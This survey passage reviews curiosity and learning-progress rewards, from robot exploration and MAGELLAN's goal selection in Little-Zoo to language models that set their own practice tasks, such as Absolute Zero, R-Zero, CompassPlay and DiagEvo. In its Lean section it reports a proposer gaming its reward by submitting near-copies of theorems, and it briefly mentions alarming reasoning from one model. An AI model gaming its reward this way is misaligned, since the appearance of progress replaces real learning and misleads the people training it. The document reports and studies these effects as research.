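Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, start from a broader aim, which is to reduce the world-model's error on everything the agent has seen so far. Measuring this after every step would mean testing the model on its entire history each time. But most of the sum cancels. Suppose the error on pushing a cone goes from 0.60 to 0.45, then to 0.30, and ends at 0.20. The reductions are 0.15, 0.15 and 0.10, and their total of 0.40 is simply the first error minus the last. If the agent values later improvements as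 much as immediate ones, the reward for an observation should therefore be

reward = current error − error that will remain at the end of training

This gives 0 for the empty floor, 0.40 for the cone and 0 for the static, since all of the static's error will remain.

The agent cannot know the final error in advance, so a second network, the critic, learns to estimate it. Each step runs as follows.

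1. The world-model makes a prediction, and the system measures its error.
2. The world-model learns from the observation.
3. The system measures the error again, and the critic learns to predict this second figure.
4. The reward is the first error minus the critic's estimate.

The second figure only approximates the final error. It is much too high for something the agent has just begun to learn, but it falls as the world-model improves. Using this figure directly would give the one-step progress reward that Schmidhuber proposed in 1991. The critic improves on this by averaging over many visits and generalizing to similar places. Its task is also easier than the world-model's, because it has to learn only how hard something is to predict. Like Haber and colleagues' network, the critic is a self-model, but it predicts the error that will remain after practice instead of the error the agent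 would make now.

Bhaskara and Wang tested the method on a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Each cell in one half always shows the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, and each cell in the other half shows a new random pattern on every visit. After the agent had moved for 35,000 steps, they measured the world-model's error on the learnable half, averaged over five runs.

| Reward | Final error |
|---|---|
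| Raw error | 7.114 |
| One-step progress | 2.939 |
| None (random movement) | 2.348 |
| Unfamiliarity of the cell | 2.220 |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.858 |
| Same rule with the true noise level supplied | 1.736 |

The critic's estimate for the random cells came within 5% of the true noise level after 400 steps. The agent spent 71% of its last 5,000 steps in the learnable half, compared with 43% for random movement. When given the true noise level instead of the critic's estimate, the agent spent 95% of those steps there.

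The test was small, and the method has not yet been tested on camera images or a physical robot. Nothing blocks the agent's way on the grid, so random movement easily reaches the learnable half and is a strong baseline. One-step progress did worse than random movement here, which fits Kim and colleagues' finding that comparing two nearly identical models gives a poor signal. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), which proposes another reward based on learning progress, still describes exploration amid such noise as an open problem.

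### The same idea on robot arms

In October 2026 a related reward appeared in robotics. Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to See through Action*, let simulated robot arms choose their own movements in order to train a vision network, which compresses camera images and reconstructs them. The basic version rewards images that the network reconstructs badly. The full version adds a reward from a world-model that predicts how an action will change the view:

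reward = max(0, log(prediction error) − log(reference error))

The reference comes from a small network that learns from older data how large the error usually is in such a situation. If the error on static is 0.90 and the reference is also 0.90, the reward is 0. An error of 0.60 against a reference of 0.45 gives a reward of about 0.29. The researchers introduced the reference because raw prediction error favoured large, jerky movements, which change the view a lot but are not necessarily informative.

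| Reward | Reconstruction error, compared with the basic version |
|---|---|
| None (random movement) | 25.9% higher |
| Prediction error alone | 3.7% lower |
| Basic version plus raw prediction error | 6.8% lower |
| Basic version plus adjusted prediction error | 14.5% lower |

The full version reached the basic version's final accuracy after about 4 million steps instead of 10 million. On a different arm, the improvement was 9.5%. When the researchers added objects to the scene, the arm with the full reward moved about 5.5 of them by more than 5 cm in an average cycle, compared with 4.6 for the basic reward. Its reconstruction error was 17% lower on the objects and 24% lower on the arm, but only 5.6% lower over the whole image, which is mostly background.

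These gains show that the adjustment helps a robot choose useful movements, but the experiments did not test it against noise, because the scenes contained no television or similar distraction. The basic part of the reward is still a raw error, so a flickering screen might attract the arm. Zarifis and colleagues also measured only how well the network reconstructs images, and they leave it to later work to test whether the arm gets better at any task.

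All these agents use measured errors, from either the same situation or one that their networks treat as similar, to estimate what they can learn. Estimating this way becomes difficult when an agent such as MAGELLAN has to choose among thousands of goals written in language, most of which it has never tried.

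## MAGELLAN: choosing goals by predicted learning progress

Robots chose actions by learning progress long before they had goals in language. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, put Sony's robot dog AIBO on a baby's play mat with toys it could bite or bash. The robot could also turn its head, and it learned to predict what its sensors would register after each movement. Its program split the possible situations into regions and recorded the prediction errors in each. The robot usually chose the action whose region had the fastest-falling error, and about a third of the time it acted at random. In one run it first looked around, then bit and bashed in all directions, and only later aimed these actions at the right toys. In 200 simulated runs the robot always reached a period of successful biting, and in 78% of them a period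 of successful bashing, though only 34% followed the whole sequence from looking to well-aimed bashing. In a simpler simulation, where some actions had random results, a robot following learning progress learned the most interesting part of its world 2.6 times as fast as one acting at random.

The AIBO's program could divide situations into regions because each action was a set of numbers, such as the angle of the head or the strength of a blow. An instruction like "grow lion" has no such numbers. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to goals written in language. The agent is a small language model that acts in a text-based world and learns from its successes and failures. The part called MAGELLAN predicts how well the agent would do at each goal and uses these predictions to choose the next one.

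### Competence and how it changes

A goal here is an instruction together with a starting scene, because "grow lion" may be possible in one scene and impossible in another. Competence is again the probability of success, here within a fixed number of steps. Gaven and colleagues define learning progress as the future change in competence, over the next k episodes, where an episode is one attempt at a goal:

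learning progress = competence after k more episodes − competence now

The agent cannot measure in advance how much practice will improve its performance on a goal, because it would have to do the practice to find out. MAGELLAN therefore uses the change in performance over recent training, assuming that the agent will keep improving on goals where it has been improving. On an S-shaped learning curve, this misses goals where improvement has yet to start and overrates those where it has just ended.

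MAGELLAN also treats a fall in competence the same as a rise of equal size. Neural networks often get worse at old tasks while they train on new ones, and a fall in competence is a reason to return to a task. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, 2026) describes this use of absolute progress as treating recent deterioration as evidence that more training may help. If the agent's success rate at a goal has fallen from 80% to 60%, it can probably recover the lost 20 points, since it has reached 80% before.

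A drawback of absolute progress is that it counts random error as progress. If the agent's competence at a goal stays at exactly 0.5, and it compares its last 50 attempts with the 50 before them, the two success rates will by chance differ by about 0.08 on average. Impossible goals do not cause this problem, because every attempt fails.

### Predicting success at untried goals

Earlier systems estimated competence in three main ways. Some regularly tested the agent on every goal. This is accurate, but with 25,000 goals, one attempt at each after every 1,000 training episodes would add 12.5 million test episodes to a training run of 500,000. Other systems updated the estimate for a goal only when the agent practised it. This needs no test episodes, but 500,000 training episodes allow only 20 attempts per goal on average, and practice on one goal never changes the estimate for another. The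 remaining systems relied on experts to group similar goals, then tracked competence for each group as a whole. This works if the experts group the goals well, but it hides differences within a group and assumes that practice in one group has no effect on the others.

The missing element is transfer of competence, the effect of practising one goal on the agent's success at others. An agent that learns to grow carrots has probably also learned most of what it needs to grow tomatoes. MAGELLAN estimates this transfer from the text of the goals in five steps.

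1. A second copy of the agent's language model reads the goal and the scene and turns them into a list of numbers. A small added network turns those numbers into a probability of success.
2. The agent attempts a goal, and the system stores the goal and the result. It keeps the latest 5,000 results.
3. The estimator trains on a sample of these results that favours recent ones, so that about three quarters of the sample comes from the newer half. The penalty for a prediction p is −log(p) after a success and −log(1 − p) after a failure. A prediction of 0.8 therefore costs 0.22 if the agent succeeds and 1.61 if it fails.
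4. After each update, the system saves the estimator's weights and keeps the last 100 versions. Training changes only the small network and some small sets of weights added to the language model, so the system does not have to store the whole model each time.
5. To estimate progress on a goal, the system gives it to both the newest and the oldest saved version and takes the absolute difference between their predictions.

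Training moves similar goals closer together in the language model's internal representation, so a success at growing carrots also raises the estimated chance of success with tomatoes. If the older version's estimate for tomatoes was 10% and the newer version's is 30%, the agent has a reason to practise growing them even if it has never tried.

Oudeyer and colleagues considered using a neural network this way in 2007 but doubted it would work. Errors change quickly during learning, and they thought the network might generalise too far, predicting progress in situations that only looked similar to ones where the robot was improving. They split situations into separate regions partly to avoid this.

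### Choosing between four goals

The agent picks each goal at random, with probability proportional to the absolute value of its estimated progress on that goal. To find goals it would otherwise miss, it picks some with equal probability instead. The share picked this way starts at 100% and falls to 20%.

The table shows how the agent would choose among four invented goals once uniform exploration has fallen to 20%. The last column shows what would happen if the agent counted only improvement.

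| Goal | Earlier competence | Competence now | Absolute progress | Chance of practice | Chance if only improvement counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grow a carrot | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 38% | 80% |
| Grasp a chair | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 7% | 10% |
| Grow a desk | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| Grow a deer | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 49% | 5% |

The four changes add up to 0.36, so the carrot gets 0.15/0.36, or 42%, of the 80% that the agent distributes by progress. That comes to 33% of the total, and the carrot's quarter of the remaining 20% adds another 5 points.

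The agent practices the deer most because it has been forgetting how to grow one. If it counted only improvement, it would spend four fifths of its time on the carrot and might keep forgetting the deer. Either way, it spends 5% of its time on the desk, which can't be grown. This wastes little time when one goal in four is impossible, but the waste would be serious if most goals were.

### A zoo in which most goals are impossible

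To test this, Gaven and colleagues built Little-Zoo, a text world containing furniture, plants, herbivores, carnivores and water. The agent can go to an object, grasp it, or release what it is carrying onto another object. To grow a plant, it must release water on a seed. It can then give the grown plant to a baby herbivore, and the grown herbivore to a baby carnivore. Grasping an object takes at least two actions, growing a plant four, growing a herbivore seven and growing a carnivore ten. The agent may take about one and a half times the minimum number of actions.

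Combining every instruction with every scene gives almost 20 million goals, most of them impossible. A scene may lack the water, seed or animal that the instruction requires, or the instruction may be to grow a piece of furniture. Of the 25,000 goals the researchers drew for training, 80% were impossible, 16% involved only grasping, 3.2% involved growing plants and 0.7% involved growing herbivores. The remaining 0.1%, or about 30 goals, involved growing carnivores, so an agent choosing goals uniformly would attempt one of these roughly every 800 episodes.

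This mix of goals was easier than the full set, where 92% of goals are impossible. The researchers changed the proportions because uniform exploration took too long to find goals in the original mix on which the agent could make progress.

The agent used Flan-T5, a language model with 248 million parameters, which is small by current standards. Each method trained it eight times, with a different random seed and 500,000 episodes each time. MAGELLAN reached at least 90% success in all four classes of goal, while the other methods without expert-defined groups, uniform choice and tracking each goal separately, did not. The agent that tracked each goal separately mostly returned to goals it had already met, got stuck on one class before moving to the next, and never mastered the carnivores. With MAGELLAN, the agent began to practise herbivores soon after it started on plants.

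Gaven and colleagues also replaced all the training goals with new ones at ten points in one MAGELLAN run and continued training with each method for 50,000 episodes. When the agent was partway through learning to grow carnivores, MAGELLAN carried its estimates over to the new goals and did about as well as the expert groups. It had no such advantage when the agent was making no progress on any goal, because there was nothing to carry over. Late in training, agents that chose uniformly or tracked each goal separately lost some of their earlier success after the change and did not regain it.

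### How accurate the predictions were

The researchers tested the estimates on goals the agents had never practised. The table gives the average gap during training between predicted and actual success rates.

| Class of goal | MAGELLAN | Each goal tracked separately | Expert groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Grow a plant | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Grow a herbivore | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
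| Grow a carnivore | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Mean | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.09 |

Tracking each goal separately provides no data on a new goal, so this method always predicts a success rate of 0 for one. Its error therefore equals the agent's actual success rate, and its perfect result on carnivores means that its agent never grew one. The comparison with expert groups is more informative. MAGELLAN's error was within 0.02 of theirs in every class, even though it wasn't given the classes.

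The error of 0.30 on carnivores is large. Both MAGELLAN and the expert groups overestimated how well the agent's skill would carry over to carnivore goals it had not practised, much as Oudeyer and colleagues had feared. This need not lead to bad choices of goal, because the agent chooses by the difference between two predictions, and the error cancels if both are too high by the same amount. The error matters if the newer prediction is too high by more than the older one, because the difference then looks like progress. The table reports errors in estimated competence, so it doesn't show how accurate the estimates of progress were.

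The estimator also learned something about why goals are impossible. At the end of training, its internal representation grouped impossible goals by what the scene lacked, such as water or a plant. It wrongly placed a few possible carnivore goals among the impossible ones, probably because the agent had not fully mastered carnivores.

MAGELLAN is a self-model with its own copy of the language model. It learns from goals and results, which an outside observer could also record, and not from the agent's internal states. Atkinson's computer similarly modelled the students from their answers. The researchers also tried connecting the estimator more closely to the agent. When the estimator used the agent's representation for acting without adapting it, or shared one set of trainable weights with the agent, the agent learned goals up to herbivores but not carnivores. When the estimator used the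 language model's original representation, which training never changed, the agent got no further than plants. Predicting success seems to require a different representation of the goals from the one that is useful for achieving them.

### Why expert groups were still faster

MAGELLAN estimated competence about as well as the method that used expert-defined groups, yet the agent using those groups learned faster. Gaven and colleagues attribute this to exploration. When MAGELLAN's agent explored, it picked any of the 25,000 goals with equal probability, so four out of five of its picks were impossible. The other agent first picked one of five groups and then a goal within it. The experts had put all the impossible goals in one group, so only one exploratory attempt in five went to an impossible goal.

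The difference is largest for the rarest goals. With exploration at 20%, the agent with expert groups tries a carnivore goal in at least 4,000 of every 100,000 episodes, while MAGELLAN's uniform exploration leads to one in about 26. MAGELLAN's agent practices carnivore goals more often only after its estimator has detected progress on them or on similar goals.

The expert-grouped method therefore had a large advantage that most real problems would not offer, because someone had to know beforehand which goals were impossible. The researchers say the method would have failed completely if the groups had mixed possible and impossible goals. MAGELLAN's own clusters could perhaps provide a similar advantage if the agent explored by choosing a cluster first, but the experiments did not test this.

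Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising their results to real-world open-ended learning, because they used small language models in a tightly controlled setting. Their warning is justified, because Little-Zoo has only a few rules, its classes of goals build on each other in a fixed order, and words like "carrot" and "lion" reveal much about what a goal requires. Language may be a poorer guide elsewhere, since two requests to fix a bug can read almost the same but differ greatly in difficulty. People also supplied all the goals, the check for success and the aim of doing equally well on every goal.

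### Using the estimator for a second purpose

No independent group seems to have repeated the Little-Zoo experiment yet. Several of the same researchers used MAGELLAN again in a larger system, described in *HERAKLES* (Carta, Gaven and colleagues, 2025). The system plays Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, and has 17 goals, such as collecting wood and making a pickaxe. A language model with 7 billion parameters breaks a goal into subgoals, and a much smaller network carries them out.

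Here the system uses a competence estimator similar to MAGELLAN's in two ways. It chooses what to practise based on changes in estimated competence, and it uses current competence to determine which subgoals the language model can choose from. If the small network has an estimated 90% chance of collecting wood from its present position, that subgoal is offered 90% of the time. Every subgoal has a small minimum chance of being offered, because otherwise a skill with a low estimate would never get any practice and its estimate would never rise.

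After 250,000 steps, HERAKLES scored higher than the three systems it was compared with. All four used MAGELLAN to choose their goals, and 17 goals are few enough to test one by one, so this result is not evidence for MAGELLAN.

### When following progress is the wrong choice

The study by Pappalardo and colleagues is a better test of the underlying idea, though not of MAGELLAN's estimator. They show that always practising the goal with the most expected progress is the best policy if three conditions hold:

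- all goals matter equally;
- practising one goal has no immediate effect on competence at the others;
- practising one goal does not change how much the agent can learn from later practice.

Little-Zoo meets the first condition but not the other two. An agent that cannot grow plants cannot grow herbivores, so practice on plants is worth more than the progress on plants alone. MAGELLAN detects transfer only after success at one goal raises its estimates for others. It does not predict which goals will lead to progress on others.

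Pappalardo and colleagues add such predictions with the help of a language model. Before training starts, it reads descriptions of the goals and the learner and judges which goals would help with which others. The system then scores each goal roughly as follows:

score = absolute progress × (the goal's own importance + α × the value of what it leads to)

The parameter α sets how much future benefits count. The language model also lists skills that would show the agent is ready for a goal it has never achieved. For instance, an agent that often collects 32 pieces of wood may be ready to try for 64. The list is useful because past progress is zero for both impossible goals and those just within reach, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

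They tested the system on 256 goals in Craftax, a survival game. When all goals counted equally, choosing goals by absolute progress alone worked better than choosing uniformly or favouring goals of intermediate difficulty. With the ordinary learner, the language model's forecasts sped up early learning but hardly changed the final result. The forecasts helped more when the learner could use skills it had learned for other goals, raising average success from 25.5% to 31.3%.

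The gains were much larger when only one goal mattered. After about 1.5 billion steps, the agent with forecasts placed a furnace in 79% of attempts and reached the dungeon in 44%, compared with 0% and 2% for the agent that followed progress alone. But this comparison put the progress-only agent at a disadvantage. Since only the target had any importance, that agent gave no weight to progress on the steps towards it and chose among all the other goals at random. Results also varied a lot between the five runs of each method.

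*Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) suggests another change, still untested, for agents that can adapt to a task over several attempts. Such an agent could compare the competence it reaches after adapting with the competence it used to reach, so a poor first attempt would not hide real progress.

### Progress or intermediate difficulty

The choice of problems also matters when developers train language models to solve mathematics and logic problems. In a common method, the model answers each problem several times, and training favours the answers that score above the group's average. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from them. With eight answers, this happens less than 1% of the time at a competence of 0.5, but 66% of the time at 0.95. Problems of intermediate difficulty are therefore the most useful for a single training step.

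In *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) select such problems with a small network that predicts the model's success rate. Like Gaven and colleagues, they object to tracking each problem separately, because most problems come up too rarely and the estimates go out of date as the model changes. Their network applies what it learns from some problems to others. Training was up to twice as fast as with uniform choice. Their method also matched or beat methods that test candidate problems first, while generating up to 69% fewer answers.

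This supports MAGELLAN's way of estimating competence but not its way of using the estimates. A rule that favours intermediate difficulty will keep choosing a problem on which the model is stuck at a 50% success rate, while a rule based on progress will eventually drop it. *PAC* (2026) describes a method that combines the two considerations by dividing training between types of task according to how large an update each could produce and whether the model's scores on it have recently risen. On reasoning tasks, the method's final average scores were higher than those of random choice or a rule that considered only update size.

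## Language models that set their own practice tasks

MAGELLAN and the methods that favour problems of intermediate difficulty choose from tasks that already exist. In self-play training, a language model also writes the tasks. A proposer invents a task, a solver attempts it several times, and a procedure checks the answers. The solver learns from its results, and the proposer's reward depends on how well the solver did. As the solver improves, familiar tasks bring the proposer less reward, so it has to invent harder ones. People still decide how the two roles train, though a system named SEAL leaves part of that choice to the model.

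### Absolute Zero: tasks that a computer can check

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used one model to both set and solve practice tasks based on short Python programs. Each task has a program, an input and an output, and the solver has to supply whichever part is missing. For example, given a program that doubles a number and adds one, and the input 3, the solver has to supply the output, 7.

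- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the 3 and has to predict the 7.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the 7 and has to find an input that produces it.
- In induction, it sees some inputs with their outputs and a short description, and has to write a program that also works on hidden examples.

For deduction and abduction, the proposer receives a few earlier tasks and writes a different program with an input. The computer runs the program to get the output, so the proposer doesn't need to be able to solve its own task. The computer rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different results on two runs. It also checks the solver's attempts by running code. The process can start from a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

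"Zero" refers only to practice problems, since the underlying models had already learned from large amounts of human text and code. In the main experiment, a coding model with 7 billion parameters raised its average score from 56.6% to 61.6% on coding tests and from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics, although it had practised only on code. The average of its two final scores, 50.4%, was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model trained on human-written problems.

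Larger models improved more, by 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion. A Llama model, from a different family, gained only 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from human-written problems. It also occasionally produced reasoning that Zhao and colleagues found alarming, and checking the final answer does not prevent such reasoning.

### R-Zero: answers by majority vote

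*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains two copies of one model in turn, a proposer (called the challenger in the paper) and a solver. Because no program can check the answers to most questions, it treats the solver's most common answer as correct. Each round has three steps.

1. The proposer writes mathematics questions, and the solver answers each one ten times. The proposer learns from a reward based on how far the ten answers agree.
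2. The updated proposer writes 8,000 more questions, and the solver again answers each ten times. The system keeps a question only if between three and seven of the answers match the most common one.
3. The solver trains on these questions, earning 1 for the majority answer and 0 for any other.

The proposer also receives a penalty for repetition. For each question, the penalty is the fraction of the batch that belongs to the same group of near-copies. If 32 of 128 questions closely resemble each other, each receives a penalty of 0.25.

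After three rounds of R-Zero, the average mathematics score of a 4-billion-parameter model rose from 42.6% to 49.1%. According to the *R-Zero* project page, practice on questions from an untrained proposer raised it only to 44.4%. The average gain on three general reasoning tests was either about 8 points or about 5, because the project page gives a starting score of 37.4% for one test and the paper gives 50.6%. The model scored up to 2.35 points higher when it was trained on human-labelled problems after R-Zero than when it was trained on those problems alone.

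### What the two rewards favour

Absolute Zero bases the proposer's reward on s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

reward = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and 0 if s is 0 or 1

R-Zero uses p, the share of answers that match the most common one. Before the repetition penalty, the reward is

reward = 1 − 2 × |p − ½|

The table compares the two, treating p as if it were a success rate. The last column gives s(1 − s), which measures how much the results vary between attempts.

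| Success rate | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | s(1 − s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.09 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.09 |

Both rewards are low at 0.9, but they rank the other tasks in opposite orders. Zhao and colleagues write that moderately difficult tasks earn the most, but their formula gives higher rewards for harder tasks as long as the solver succeeds at least once. The reward is therefore sensitive to luck. If the solver attempts a task eight times with a competence of only 0.02, it has a 15% chance of succeeding at least once, and a single success earns the proposer 0.875.

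Huang and colleagues justify their peak at one half with a theoretical result that the distance between the solver and an ideal solver is at least proportional to s(1 − s). This is only a lower bound, so the distance could still be larger at other success rates. Also, s is the true success rate, while R-Zero measures agreement. Suppose the right answer is 12, and the solver answers 10 six times and 12 four times. Then p is 0.6 and the proposer's reward is 0.8, but the true success rate is 0.4.

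In both systems, self-knowledge comes from measuring how often the solver succeeds at a task. This avoids relying on the model's description of its own abilities, which can be fluent but wrong. Unlike MAGELLAN, neither system has a component that predicts success. Measuring takes a lot of time. In timings from *CompassPlay* (2026), estimating success rates and calculating the reward took 44% of each training step under Absolute Zero's method. The proposer probably learns something implicitly about what the solver finds hard, because training shifts it towards tasks with high rewards, but nobody can read off a forecast from it.

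### Why medium difficulty is not usefulness

A question about the result of a coin toss would earn R-Zero's highest reward and teach the solver nothing, just as static rewards agents that seek errors without teaching them anything. Absolute Zero excludes random programs, but a solver might still get half of all very long additions wrong through small slips. Practising them may not help with anything else. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) makes the same objection for models that use tools, saying that uncertainty captures "only how confused the solver is".

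The direct way to measure a task's usefulness is to train a model on it and test the result. SOAR, a system from early 2026, trains a copy of the solver on each group of invented problems and rewards the proposer for the copy's improvement on a set of reference problems. When the CompassPlay researchers rebuilt SOAR, every step required 16 short training runs. Twenty steps took 109 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), and the model ended up worse than it started. The researchers ran this version only once, and it differed from the original method in five ways, so the result is better evidence of how much computation SOAR needs than of how well it works.

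CompassPlay estimates the benefit without training a copy. It uses gradients, which are lists of numbers, one for each weight in the network, that show how a small change in the weight would affect the loss. Training moves the weights against the gradient. If a practice task and a reference task have similar gradients, a small step that improves the first should also improve the second. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

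reward = (g_task · g_ref) / (length of g_task × length of g_ref)

If a network has two weights and the reference gradient is (3, 4), a task with gradient (4, 3) gets a reward of (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96, and a task with gradient (4, −3) gets 0. Absolute Zero would reward both tasks equally if the solver succeeded at each half the time. Dividing by the gradients' lengths keeps the proposer from getting a higher reward just by finding tasks with large gradients. In single runs, the version without this division scored about 2 points lower on coding and 3 points lower on mathematics.

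The coding experiments used 32 mathematics problems with correct solutions as the reference. The solver never trained on these problems, and the proposer never saw them. The researchers kept everything else as in Absolute Zero. In a third version, they trained only the solver and gave the proposer no reward.

| | Coding | Mathematics | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-play | 46.6% | 40.5% | |
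| No reward for the proposer | 55.0% | 48.0% | 70 |
| Absolute Zero's reward | 56.9% | 47.7% | 71 |
| CompassPlay's reward | 58.4% | 50.4% | 95 |

In Absolute Zero, most of the gain came from the practice itself. Rewarding the proposer added about 2 points on coding and nothing on mathematics, though the version without that reward was run only once. Training the proposer made a much larger difference in R-Zero, possibly because R-Zero's untrained proposer never changed. Absolute Zero's proposer shared its weights with the solver, so it changed whenever the solver learned.

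CompassPlay's 1.5-point advantage on coding was fairly consistent over three runs. Its 2.65-point advantage on mathematics is less certain, because results varied by about as much between runs. Calculating gradients also takes time, so when each method had 69 GPU-hours, CompassPlay led by only about 1 point on coding and 0.7 on mathematics. It also relied on 32 human-written problems to guide the proposer toward the kind of improvement people wanted.

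The researchers also tested the reward on theorem proving in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The proposer saw a theorem that the solver had already proved, and the gradient of that proof served as the reference. A copy of the theorem has almost the same gradient as the original, so the proposer began copying as a shortcut. By round 75, 96% of the eligible new theorems were near-copies, many with only the names changed. Under the difficulty reward, this share had fallen below 1%.

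Multiplying the reward by one minus the share of words in common brought copying below 0.5%. With this correction, CompassPlay matched the difficulty reward's final result using 40% fewer GPU-hours. After 150 rounds, though, it had proved only 21 more of the 3,323 target theorems than the difficulty reward (2,031 versus 2,010), a difference that could easily be chance because each method was run only once.

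### Writing new questions about old mistakes

*Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes DiagEvo, a system much like R-Zero but with a third model, the diagnostician, that identifies what the solver gets wrong and why. The diagnostician compares a solution that reaches the majority answer with one that doesn't, finds the first point where their reasoning differs, and records the cause in general terms. In one case, the solver solved an equation with logarithms but didn't check that its solutions were allowed in the original equation. The diagnostician recorded this as a failure to check solutions after algebraic steps.

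The system stores each cause with a count of how often it recurs. A cause is "active" at first, and becomes "mastered" once the solver's answers to questions about it agree at least 70% of the time on average. New failures make it active again. The proposer writes some questions freely and aims others at active causes, choosing frequent ones more often. The share of free questions is

1 / (1 + 2 × failures under active causes / failures in the first round)

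This gives 1/3 when there are as many failures as in the first round, and 1/2 when there are half as many. Where possible, the proposer combines an active cause with a mastered one from the same area. After such practice, the solver correctly rejected x = −2, which it had earlier accepted as a solution to √(x + 6) = x. Agreement on questions about this cause rose from 48% to 75%.

Wei and colleagues tested DiagEvo on five mathematics and four general reasoning benchmarks. The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter solver. SPICE writes questions from documents, and DARC uses documents and specified difficulty levels. R-Few, from *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), adds a few human examples.

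| Method | Mathematics | General reasoning | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-play | 63.4% | 33.2% | 50.0% |
| Absolute Zero | 66.4% | 35.9% | 52.8% |
| R-Zero | 67.8% | 36.2% | 53.8% |
| SPICE | 67.9% | 36.5% | 53.9% |
| R-Few | 69.7% | 36.9% | 55.1% |
| DARC | 71.1% | 37.8% | 56.3% |
| DiagEvo | 72.3% | 38.8% | 57.4% |

DiagEvo also scored highest when tested with two other solvers. It leads R-Zero by 4.5 points in mathematics. A version that only wrote questions freely scored 69.5%, 2.8 points below the full system, so the list of causes and the questions aimed at them account for that much of the lead, and other changes account for the rest. Diagnosis takes only 5.7% of training time. Replacing the 4-billion-parameter diagnostician with one of 235 billion parameters added only one point in mathematics.

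The list is the closest thing in these systems to a self-description in words, but a different model writes it. That model had already been trained to follow instructions, so DiagEvo has outside help that R-Zero lacks. The diagnosis also treats the majority answer as correct. If the majority is wrong, the diagnostician may be comparing a correct solution with a wrong one, and may record the correct step as the mistake.

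### Starting without human text

Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, used no human text in training. They started with two randomly initialised networks, a generator that writes programs in a tiny programming language and a learner that practises predicting the programs' output one byte at a time. Any sequence of instructions is a valid program, so the generator can begin with random sequences.

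The researchers first considered rewarding output that was hard to predict, but a program can achieve this by inserting random bytes. Instead, their reward compares the learner's gradient on a program's output with how its weights have changed since halfway through training so far:

reward = |gradient · (scaling × (weights at the halfway point − weights now))|

Apart from the scaling added by the training method, the product is roughly the loss on this output at the halfway point minus the current loss. The reward is therefore a form of absolute learning progress, close to the one MAGELLAN uses for goals. Random bytes should get little reward, because their gradients have no consistent relation to what the learner has been learning.

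The generator soon found programs for recognisable sequences. It found the Fibonacci numbers by round 512, while random sampling would be expected to take more than 53,000 rounds. The learner also became better at predicting text, images, speech, music and DNA, although it had never trained on natural data. Its error fell steadily with more computing power, and much faster than when the programs came from a fixed random distribution. Given enough examples in its input, it could reverse strings and look up matching items almost perfectly. Practice on human-designed grammars worked better for text and code, but worse for images, music and speech.

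This is the case with the least human input, but people still fixed a good deal:

- the programming language, including ten ready-made shortcuts;
- the design of both networks and the method of training them;
- the reward, which they picked after trying several on a small scale;
- the rules for changing successful programs and bringing back old ones;
- settings such as the learning rate, which they tuned using the learner's error on web text and DNA.

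Natural data therefore influenced the settings, though not the weights directly. All the models had fewer than 25 million parameters, so it isn't clear whether the method works for models large enough to be useful. Cowsik and colleagues acknowledge that such models cannot learn facts about the world from programs alone, whatever their size.

### Why the gains stop

R-Zero's improvement does not last. The table shows the average mathematics score after each round for three sizes of model.

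| Parameters | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 16.8% | 27.4% | 27.2% | 25.1% | 25.2% |
| 1.7 billion | 32.7% | 39.2% | 39.2% | 37.0% | 38.3% |
| 4 billion | 42.6% | 48.1% | 48.4% | 49.1% | 46.5% |

The larger models peak later, but all three decline. DiagEvo delays the peak. Its mathematics score peaked at 72.3% in round 5 and fell to 71.4% by round 7, while the version without diagnosis peaked in round 3. Absolute Zero has a reliable verifier, but its smallest model also appeared to stop improving on the kinds of task it practised. Its larger models kept improving past 200 training steps.

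Wrong majority votes are one cause. In the example where the solver answers 10 six times and 12 four times, training rewards the wrong answer, 10, and makes it more common next time. Using GPT-4o's answers as the standard, Huang and colleagues found that the share of correct majority answers fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third, as the questions became harder. In a separate check, 63% of the labels were correct after the first round when one model both wrote and answered the questions, compared with 71% when two models split the roles. The single model's performance began to fall after that round. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it has written itself.

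But label errors cannot fully explain the decline. The smallest model began to decline when 71% of its labels were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still at its peak with 49% correct. Huang and colleagues suggest that training a model only on its own output may also reduce its variety or amplify its biases. Variety matters, since removing the repetition penalty lowered the mathematics score by 3.3 points. But the penalty compares wording, so it can miss the same problem told with a new story. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026), which proposes another remedy, describes the penalty's effect as "surface-level diversity". *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a reward for questions on which several versions of the solver disagree.

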